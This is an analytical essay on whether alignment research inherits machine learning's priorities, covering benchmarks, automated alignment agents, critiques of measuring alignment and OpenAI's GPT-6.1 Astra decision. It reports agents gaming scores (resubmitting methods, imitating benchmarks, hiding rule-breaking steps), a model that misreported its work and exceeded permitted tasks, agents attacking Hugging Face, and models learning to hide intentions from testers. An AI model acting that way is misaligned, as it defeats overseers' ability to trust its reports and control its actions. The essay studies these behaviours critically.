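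The paper's main finding is that researchers distrust leaderboards but continue to use them as rough guides. This is hard to reconcile with its report that five of the eight participants had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. The interviewer showed participants examples of leaderboards, so some of their distrust may have been a first impression. The sample is also small and was recruited through one university department and its contacts, and none of the fields listed is alignment. Still, the difference between fields suggests how a leaderboard can influence research without anyone trusting it. If authors expect reviewers to ask for a comparison with the top-ranked model, they will run one even if they think the ranking is poor.

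### Automating the research that has a score

Scores matter even more when the researcher is a machine, because a machine working alone needs a way to tell whether its last attempt helped. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did alignment research on smaller models. An earlier system, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), had reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias on tests for those failures.

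Chen and colleagues chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and leaks of private information, partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. They contrast these with problems where success is hard to judge, such as supervising a system more capable than its supervisors.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. Another model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score, and tried again.

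The score was based on three to five benchmarks. On each one, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a score from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 was perfect, closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* shares together and takes the *n*th root. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53 per cent but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by ignoring one of the tests. The team also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's scores on three tests of general ability.

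The methods improved the scores for all ten failures, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap according to Anthropic, where much of the work took place. More importantly, the leading method for each failure also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In almost every comparison, they also reduced the failure in simulated conversations that Petri, a separate auditing tool, generated to provoke bad behaviour. The gains didn't carry over in this way when agents had only one benchmark to work on. This is good evidence that a varied set of tests can support real improvement where a single test does not.

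How the agents compare with people is less clear. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, each of whom had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures that those ideas addressed. But the agents repeatedly tested their ideas and used the results to improve them, which the researchers couldn't do. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised it, as it would for a company that publishes the best of ten scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't present this as a direct comparison.

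Anthropic's summary can make the difference seem larger. On deception, it reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and human researchers closed 20 per cent, but the agents' figure comes from their best methods, while the human figure is an average over six researchers. It also mentions that the agents' best method did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, which is a much narrower lead.

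A monitoring model found that agents had tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4 per cent, and Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a step that broke the rules. The true number could be higher, since the monitor was itself based on Claude Opus 4.8 and may have missed some cases. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, because this model's written reasoning still tends to reveal such attempts.

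Most of the agents' work refined existing ideas. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the proposed methods used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Scores kept rising while the range of ideas stayed flat or narrowed slightly. Reviewers at a machine learning conference might not consider such work very novel, but it is the kind of patient repair that researchers have had little incentive to do.

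In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, it found a method that closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Chen and colleagues measured only the ten failures that the agent was trying to fix, whereas a company's own training has to deal with many others, so the close scores don't mean that the two models were almost equally well aligned. Anthropic adds that some failures may be so rare or new that no benchmark for them exists.

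*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that work without a reliable score is riskier to automate. Many important alignment tasks are hard to supervise, it argues, so automated research on them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a model that was not safe. This could happen even if the agents doing the research had no wish to deceive anyone.

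Automation could widen the gap between problems that have a benchmark and problems that don't. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour in model usage, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. If cheap agents make rapid progress on sycophancy scores, companies might spend more on other problems they can score. They might also let agents handle the measurable failures and free their researchers for the rest. Chen and colleagues hope that people will choose or build the benchmarks, agents will search for promising methods, and people will refine the results. There is little evidence so far about which of these will happen.

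*Optimization Is Not All You Need* (Hua and Raley, 2026) treats alignment as part of a broader culture that values only measurable improvement. That description fits a score-driven search by agents fairly well, but it is less fair to the people who designed this one, since they and Anthropic discuss at some length what their scores leave out.

### Whether anyone can benchmark alignment

LaCroix makes a more fundamental objection, which would apply even to much better tests. To measure how far a system is from doing what people want, researchers would need a formal statement of what they want. Developers can rarely write one, so they train systems on a proxy, something easier to measure that they hope will lead to the same result. They can't reliably measure the gap between the proxy and the real aim; if they could, they could use that measurement to design a better proxy. LaCroix concludes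 that measuring degrees of misalignment is impossible in principle for sufficiently complex aims.

His example is software that predicts where crime will occur. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but developers can't observe future crimes, so they use records of past arrests. Those records depend heavily on where the police have patrolled. The software sends officers back to the same neighbourhoods, where they make more arrests, which seem to confirm the prediction. A benchmark that scored the software on how well it predicted arrests would repeat the mistake of using arrests to measure crime, and the software could get an excellent score.

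LaCroix and Luccioni raise a related problem for tests of ethics. Some researchers have tried to assess self-driving cars with versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Philippa Foot introduced the case to examine why an act might be permissible despite its foreseeable bad effects. If a benchmark's creators mark one choice as correct, they assume an answer to the question the case was meant to explore.

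A defender of benchmarks can reply that people can recognize some failures without a complete account of what they want. A doctor can tell that a patient has dangerously high blood pressure without a formal definition of health. Similarly, if pressure from a user leads a model to state something it has good reason to regard as false, researchers can count this as a failure of honesty without settling what honesty requires in every case. LaCroix's argument is about measuring overall degrees of alignment, so he could accept that tests detect particular failures.

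LaCroix's argument also moves too quickly from measurement to training. A measure can be useful for checking a system and still be a bad target, because a system under enough pressure to raise a score may do so in ways nobody intended. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from their agents for this reason, and they didn't use the Petri results to choose between methods. The hidden benchmark is only another proxy, as LaCroix would point out. But when a method improves several proxies built in different ways, including some it had no chance to exploit, the gain is less likely to be a quirk of one test.

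This reply has limits too, because different tests can miss the same problem. In the predictive policing case, ten benchmarks built from arrest records would give consistent but wrong results. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' benchmarks could all show a model becoming less sycophantic while its answers became harder for users to check, if none of them measured that.

LaCroix's objection succeeds against a single score for how aligned a system is, but not against tests for particular failures. A company that finds deception in such a test has a reason to delay a release, whatever its theory of human values. If it finds none, it still has to judge how much undetected deception would be tolerable where people will use the model. A hospital and a games company could reasonably reach different judgments from the same results.

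## Does alignment research inherit these priorities?

A company that decides how much undetected deception to tolerate is weighing safety against everything else it wants from a model. According to the inheritance claim, alignment researchers take their sense of what matters in such decisions from machine learning, and their work suffers for it. The claim combines five statements, which could be true or false separately:

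1. Machine learning researchers prize performance, generalization, efficiency and novelty over social need and the avoidance of harm.
2. Alignment researchers share people, conferences, employers and funders with the rest of machine learning.
3. These connections pass priorities on.
4. Alignment research shows the same priorities.
5. The priorities bend alignment research away from its aim.

Someone who only wants to know whether alignment research has gone wrong could concentrate on the last statement, because a bad priority does the same damage wherever it came from. But the cause matters to anyone who wants to fix the problem. New review rules might help if researchers pick up their priorities from conference reviewers, but would do little if the priorities come from customer pressure.

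### What machine learning had to pass on

The 2022 study is good evidence about machine learning's priorities, at least in highly cited papers. Its sample ends in 2019, but this matters less here than it would for a claim about the field today. The most influential papers on preference tuning appeared between 2017 and 2022, so their authors learned machine learning from papers like those in the sample.

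Machine learning researchers may care about social need and expect better performance to serve it. Better translation software, for example, does help people who need translations. But researchers seldom wrote about that connection, and newcomers who learn from published papers will mostly pick up what is written in them.

### Who writes and funds alignment research

Many alignment researchers publish at machine learning conferences. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including NeurIPS and ICML. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety (such as robustness, control and existential risk) or AI ethics (such as fairness, accountability and present social harms). Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only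 ethics keywords and 609 both. Three of the conferences specialize in these subjects, but they published only about 1,600 papers in total, so more than a thousand safety papers must have gone through review at general conferences. We can't tell what share of all safety research this is, because the study leaves out preprints, journals and company reports.

Companies clearly have a large influence too. OpenAI and Anthropic produced three of the four heavily cited papers from which Smart and colleagues built their sample. This shows who wrote work that others build on, but it doesn't show who writes most alignment research, and a count of alignment authors comparable to the 2022 study's corporate figures is hard to find. Some influential work comes from elsewhere, such as the research on safetywashing, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, led together with several universities.

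There is even less information about funding. Companies pay for their own alignment teams, and the UK government funds some research through its Alignment Project. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that grantmaking bodies now fund AI safety too. According to Roytburg and Miller, much of the field's direction comes from effective altruism, a movement that treats reducing existential risk as a moral priority. A funder with that motive probably expects different things from a grant than a company expects from its research budget. Without totals for each source, though, nobody can say which kind of funder has more influence.

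Alignment research shares conferences and some employers with machine learning, but it has its own funders and motives. Its ties to AI ethics, the neighbouring field most concerned with social need and harm, seem weaker.

### How far apart safety and ethics researchers are

Roytburg and Miller took authors with at least two papers in the set and linked those who had written a paper together. They report that 83.1 per cent of links joined people in the same field. This figure seems to describe only specialists. It matches their separate figures for safety (73.5 per cent) and ethics (68.2 per cent) to the decimal place if the calculation leaves out authors who work on both fields, or assigns each of them to one. Authors who work on both make up just over half of the network, so the two fields are probably less separate than the 83.1 per cent figure suggests.

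The specialists co-author within their own field more often than chance would predict. By a rough calculation from the same figures, only about 51 per cent of their links would have stayed within one field if they had chosen co-authors regardless of field.

The study also emphasizes that a few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But when the researchers shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. These authors would connect almost any two groups in the network, so their role is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular. Better evidence that the fields are far apart is that only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are within five links of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

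The co-authorship network would also miss influence between researchers who constantly read and cite each other but never write together, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge. It leaves out the other 96,000 papers, so it can't show any closeness between safety researchers and the rest of machine learning. Testing whether alignment shares researchers with the rest of machine learning would require including those papers and counting how often safety researchers also write about making models more capable.

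### How priorities could spread

If alignment researchers work closely with other machine learning researchers and have similar priorities, they might have learned those priorities from their colleagues. But there are at least two other possible explanations for the similarity.

| Explanation | Where the priorities should be strongest |
|---|---|
| Researchers learn them from machine learning | In papers for machine learning reviewers, whoever employs the authors |
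| Commercial pressure pushes both fields towards them | In work by companies that sell models, wherever they publish it |
| Any engineering field needs them | In every field that builds and tests systems, including those with no link to machine learning |

There is some evidence for learning. Nearly all the researchers Bhatt and colleagues interviewed said they highlight different aspects of their work for different communities. Ren and colleagues describe a safety topic that drifted towards ordinary machine learning. Early researchers on corruption robustness (how well models cope with damaged inputs, such as blurred images) proposed measures that controlled for a model's general ability, but later researchers moved to measures that rise with ability. We would expect this if a small field gradually adopted the habits of a larger one, although researchers in any competitive field might drift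 towards the scores that are easiest to raise.

AI ethics is a useful comparison because its researchers use the same venues. More than a thousand ethics papers must also have appeared at the general conferences, so sharing a venue doesn't stop people from making social harm their subject, though it might affect how they write about it. In 2022, Birhane and others studied papers from two AI ethics conferences and called for even this work to pay more attention to the unequal effects of algorithms.

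Commercial pressure is a more natural explanation for some habits. Smart and colleagues quote a critic who says that, because of financial incentives, "alignment work often turns into product development in disguise". A win rate measures whether customers will prefer a company's model to a rival's, which the company wants to know anyway. But commercial pressure does not explain machine learning's own habits well. In the 2022 study, the older papers mentioned social needs no more often than the newer ones, although they had far fewer corporate ties.

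The needs of engineering explain well why alignment research values efficiency, since nobody can use a safety method that costs more than the system it protects. They don't explain how researchers usually score safety tests. Safety engineering requires distinguishing a minor failure from a disaster, but Yu and colleagues found that few safety benchmarks do this. Researchers who count every failure equally are following machine learning's practice instead.

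Alignment research can also come to resemble machine learning without anyone's priorities changing, if people start to call ordinary machine learning "safety". Ren and colleagues suggest three ways this happens. Readers may assume a paper is about safety because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it. A company may present a gain in ability as a gain in safety to look responsible, particularly when regulators are paying attention. A researcher may describe capability work as safety work to win a grant. Ren and colleagues don't count how often any of this happens, but it is a problem for anyone who samples papers by their labels. If a fifth of the papers in a sample were relabelled capability work, the sample would show machine learning's priorities even if no alignment researcher had inherited them.

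The explanations can all be partly right, and the best one may differ by priority. The claim that researchers learned their priorities from machine learning is strongest for the habit of averaging over equally weighted cases and weakest for efficiency. A better test would follow researchers who move from a company to a non-profit but keep publishing at the same conferences. If they keep praising the same things in their papers, commercial pressure is probably not the main cause.

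### Three aims called alignment

Whether alignment research shares machine learning's priorities depends on which research we mean. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three aims that researchers call alignment.

| Aim | What researchers try to align | What they try to align it with |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour they can measure in a model | The intentions of its developers |
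| Social judiciousness | Systems in real use, including their social setting | A moral or social standard from outside |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of very advanced future systems | Goals that would not lead a system to take control from people |

A recommender system shows how the aims differ. It succeeds at task reliability if it delivers the clicks its developers want, but fails at social judiciousness if it also makes its users addicted or more polarized. Takeover becomes a concern only if the system pursues clicks in ways that its developers can no longer stop.

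Task reliability is close to performance by definition. Jha and colleagues treat a system as misaligned in this sense whenever its output falls short of the most competent output possible. They also include in this category tuning language models to behave as users or developers want, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned on human feedback. Researchers cannot pursue this aim without an interest in performance, so it would be odd to accuse them of inheriting that interest. The 94-paper review started from papers on preference tuning, so much of the evidence about what alignment researchers value comes from the branch where a resemblance to machine learning is least surprising.

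Researchers who want to avoid an AI takeover have reason to distrust performance gains. If a new method makes a model state fewer falsehoods, someone concerned with social judiciousness will probably welcome it because the model will spread less misinformation. Someone worried about takeover may not, since a model with a more accurate picture of the world may also understand its own situation better and be better at deceiving its testers. Similarly, training a model so that its written reasoning never looks objectionable pleases users but may teach it to hide its intentions.

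Jha and colleagues conclude from such conflicts that no single aim can unify the field. That doesn't follow, because one aim can include considerations that sometimes conflict. A doctor's single aim may be to make a patient well, even though a strong painkiller can relieve the patient's pain while worsening an addiction. But the examples do show that progress on one kind of alignment can set back another, which is reason enough not to make the inheritance claim about alignment research as a whole.

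They also consider the objection that the aims rarely conflict in practice. They agree that some projects, such as removing dangerous or biased material from training data, serve several aims, but they have found no good argument that this is typical. Roytburg and Miller are more optimistic and want shared benchmarks, such as a test that requires a model to resist jailbreaks and treat groups of people fairly at the same time. Jha and colleagues call plans to unify the fields premature. They argue for separate groups of reviewers partly by citing Roytburg and Miller's study, which they mistakenly describe as an analysis of citations. Building a few shared tests seems a reasonable way to find out how often the aims conflict, and the fields wouldn't have to merge first.

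### Theory outside the conferences

Theoretical work on AI takeover is a hard case for the claim that alignment research inherits the priorities of machine learning. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose arguments don't depend on training or testing a model. One such argument concerns instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as money or computing power. A machine whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to win at chess could both do better with more computers. Theorists discuss these ideas in books and on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared in this tradition around 2016, according to Jha and colleagues, and researchers in companies and universities took it up later.

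This work has no test scores, no baseline to beat and no labelling costs to reduce, and it is almost entirely about harm. Researchers in this branch do value a kind of generality, since their arguments are supposed to hold for any sufficiently capable system. They also often represent a system's goals as a set of preferences to satisfy. But both ideas came from philosophy and economics rather than from machine learning. These researchers also had their aims before they had much to do with modern machine learning, so it is more accurate to say that they later adopted the field's methods than that they inherited its aims.

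Theory is a good counterexample to the inheritance claim only if it still matters in current research. Ren and colleagues, who dislike it, say that it has heavily influenced the priorities of AI safety. They describe it as a top-down approach that starts from large risks and reasons back to problems for machine learning researchers, and they call it "a counterproductive paradigm". They think it is too little like machine learning, because the researchers who use it rely on chains of argument where they should measure. Critics of the alignment research that the inheritance claim targets make nearly the opposite complaint. Both complaints can be right if they are about different research.

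Theorists who publish at machine learning conferences seem to feel some pressure to conform. Jha and colleagues published their paper at ICML without running an experiment, so the conference accepts conceptual work. But they spend part of the paper answering the objection that it contains no statistics, surveys or analysis of research trends. They reply that someone has to work out what the disagreements are before anyone can count them.

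### When a borrowed priority does damage

The origin of a priority doesn't discredit it. Medical researchers adopted the randomized trial partly from agricultural research, where scientists had used it to compare crops, and that history is no reason to doubt drug trials. A critic who claims that machine learning's priorities distort alignment research has to show that those priorities make researchers worse at achieving their aim. People disagree about whether this happens partly because they disagree about what alignment research should achieve.

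### Critics who want other people involved

Smart and colleagues draw on two groups of critics who argued in 2024 that the main questions in alignment were never technical. Ahmed and others argue that the AI safety community's research and policy proposals have converged on a narrow set of technical solutions, and that the community ignores work from outside its disciplinary and ideological boundaries. Lindström and others argue that researchers oversimplify goals such as harmlessness and then apply them inconsistently.

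The strongest form of this argument is about evidence. To make systems act as people intend or value, researchers need to know what people value and how a system affects them. Social scientists have methods for finding this out, and the people affected know things that nobody else does. A benefits office could install a chatbot that answers every question politely and correctly, but claimants might still lose money because they can no longer reach a human official. Claimants would notice this long before a researcher who only tests the chatbot's answers. On this view, many harms follow from ordinary decisions about what to build, what data to use and where to install the system, rather than from surprising behaviour by a model.

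The label "aligned" can also affect decisions outside research. The European Parliament uses Anthropic's models to give people access to its archives. According to Smart and colleagues, the Parliament chose the models because Anthropic claimed that its constitutional method makes them value-aligned, although nobody had independently evaluated the method. If that account is right, the Parliament relied on a claim that began in a technical paper instead of a public assessment.

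Engineers often reply that such criticism gives them nothing to implement. Roytburg and Miller report this as the "scoping argument" that a call for justice or inclusion doesn't tell anyone how to change a model's training. That is a fair complaint about some papers, but not every remedy has to change training. The benefits office could keep a telephone line open. Researchers could also let affected people help choose the principles or comparisons that a model learns from, which is specific enough to implement.

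The critics' case is weaker for research on takeover avoidance. Interviews with users won't reveal whether a future system would hide its goals from its developers. Many critics respond that attention to such speculative dangers draws money and talent away from existing harms. This might be a good reason to fund less of that research, but it isn't evidence that machine learning's priorities have distorted it. Ahmed and others' complaint about narrow boundaries might apply to theorists too, but if so, an emphasis on test scores is unlikely to be the cause.

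### Safety researchers who doubt preference tuning

Other critics want alignment research to become less like product development so that it can concentrate on the worst dangers. Ren and colleagues include the argument that preference tuning is "business alignment". Developers reduce human values to preferences, then keep only the preferences that matter for paid work, such as which summary is clearer or which program runs. A model trained on these comparisons becomes a better office assistant, but it could remain just as likely to help with a crime.

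The argument is partly about where researchers are most needed. Companies will pay to improve office assistants whether or not anyone calls that safety work. Safety researchers who also do this work have less time for problems that customers don't notice or that get worse as models improve.

Ren and colleagues classify the "business alignment" argument as intuitive and therefore unreliable, but their measurements lead them to a similar view. They ask why preference alignment is a distinct safety problem if developers can improve it by adding computing power. The answer may lie in the cases that average preferences hide. Preference tuning also taught assistants to refuse some dangerous requests, as in Anthropic's work on harmlessness, and a customer who only wants good summaries would not have paid for that. The criticism therefore applies to much of the tuning for helpfulness, but much less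 to tuning that makes a model refuse what its user wants.

On this view, the problem is that work on performance is labeled alignment research, more than that performance goals have corrupted alignment research itself. The label is still misleading if funders and regulators believe that a popular model must be safe.

### The deliberate case for benchmarks

Some researchers think alignment should copy machine learning more closely in its use of benchmarks. The safetywashing paper opens with a remark by the computer scientist David Patterson: "For better or worse, benchmarks shape a field." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed the study and wrote its lists of arguments. He and his colleagues accept that benchmarks have this influence and want to use it deliberately.

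The paper argues that a benchmark shows people how good a model is at something and starts a competition to improve. Without one, researchers have to decide by argument what is worth working on. To show how little this settles, the paper gives plausible arguments for and against working on several topics. For example, one could argue that developers needn't work on defences because a superintelligent system would never fall for a crude trick, or that they should because even highly evolved animals fall for optical illusions. When tested, more capable models did better on older tests of altered text but worse against jailbreaks, which neither argument would have predicted.

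A well-designed benchmark could direct competition towards safety. On WMDP, the test of weapons knowledge, a larger model usually scores worse, so a company that wants a better score has to remove the dangerous knowledge. Ren and colleagues want to build this kind of control into the scoring because they don't trust researchers to follow informal rules, a problem illustrated by the history of corruption robustness.

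Hendrycks and his colleagues offer the best answer to the charge that alignment researchers use benchmarks out of habit. They acknowledge how benchmarks affect a field and still choose to use them. They also reject the assumption that making a model more capable makes it safer, since a model that knows more chemistry can also be more help to someone planning a poisoning.

The study's weakness is its proposed definition of AI safety as research goals that are empirically separable from general progress in ability. That definition mostly excludes truthfulness, because scores on the usual test rise with ability. This may be a good reason to expect less need for special research on truthfulness, but it doesn't show that models will become truthful enough for a court or a hospital, where someone would still have to check. The study also leaves out several safety topics, including transparency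 and hidden triggers in models, because they had no well-established benchmarks. A field that took its priorities from such studies could neglect a danger because nobody had found a way to score it.

The criticism of theory has a similar gap. The measurements show that people are bad at guessing which test scores rise with general ability, but not that they are bad at noticing dangers. Ren and colleagues accept that speculation can be useful for noticing dangers. For example, someone had to imagine that a system might resist being switched off before anyone could test for it.

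Shared tests help when researchers know roughly what failure looks like and can keep a model's general ability from raising its score. They do more damage when people assume the available scores cover everything that matters. Efficiency and generalization also have to be judged by how well they serve a particular aim, and the same priority can help one branch of alignment research and mislead researchers in another.

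### What OpenAI said and what it decided

A company's decision to release or hold back a model shows what it will give up for the values researchers praise in their papers and benchmarks. OpenAI released one model and held back another within a month.

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, chief executive Sam Altman called it the company's "most aligned model ever" in an interview reported in Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. In *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI makes its case mainly by comparing Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. For instance, the company says that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. Machine learning researchers report progress in much the same way, as an improvement over a baseline.

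*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Astra improved on Sol in practice but objects to the broader claim that it is better aligned, arguing that good scores on everyday tasks can't establish this. The post says, "If you mean 'better on the evals,' say that." OpenAI itself moved some way towards this position in a 9 September revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which warns that a model isn't shown to be reliable across settings just because no failures were observed.

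On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking first. It had improved in other ways, and was less likely to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

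OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of alignment tests, even though the model worked harder than the last one. This counts against the strongest version of the inheritance claim, on which performance always takes priority. OpenAI also used the tests as a minimum standard, which every candidate can fail, rather than as a leaderboard, where some model comes first even if all of them are bad.

Why OpenAI shelved the model is harder to know, because a company that cared only about its legal position might have made the same decision. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* describes the pressure on the company at the time. Its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test that summer. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents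 was due that week.

Customers also dislike failures of this kind. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder doesn't want it to open her email, or to claim to have finished when it hasn't. Under Jha and colleagues' division, this behaviour is a failure of task reliability in such an agent, but would be a step towards a takeover in a much more powerful system. We therefore can't tell from the decision which of these concerned OpenAI more. A clearer case would be a model that users loved but that failed a test for a danger they would never see.

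OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the alignment decision. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company presented the new version as its most capable for complex professional work, and as better than a rival's model on one benchmark at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI was again competing on the familiar values of performance and efficiency. This doesn't show that the company had lowered its standard, since a news report about a launch may leave out safety results published elsewhere.

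A single case also can't show how often alignment takes priority. Suppose a company finds serious problems in ten models, shelves one and releases the other nine. The shelved model will make the news, while the problems in the others may appear only in long technical documents. To tell which priority usually prevails, outsiders would need to know the standard a company set before testing and the results for every model it tested, including those it released.
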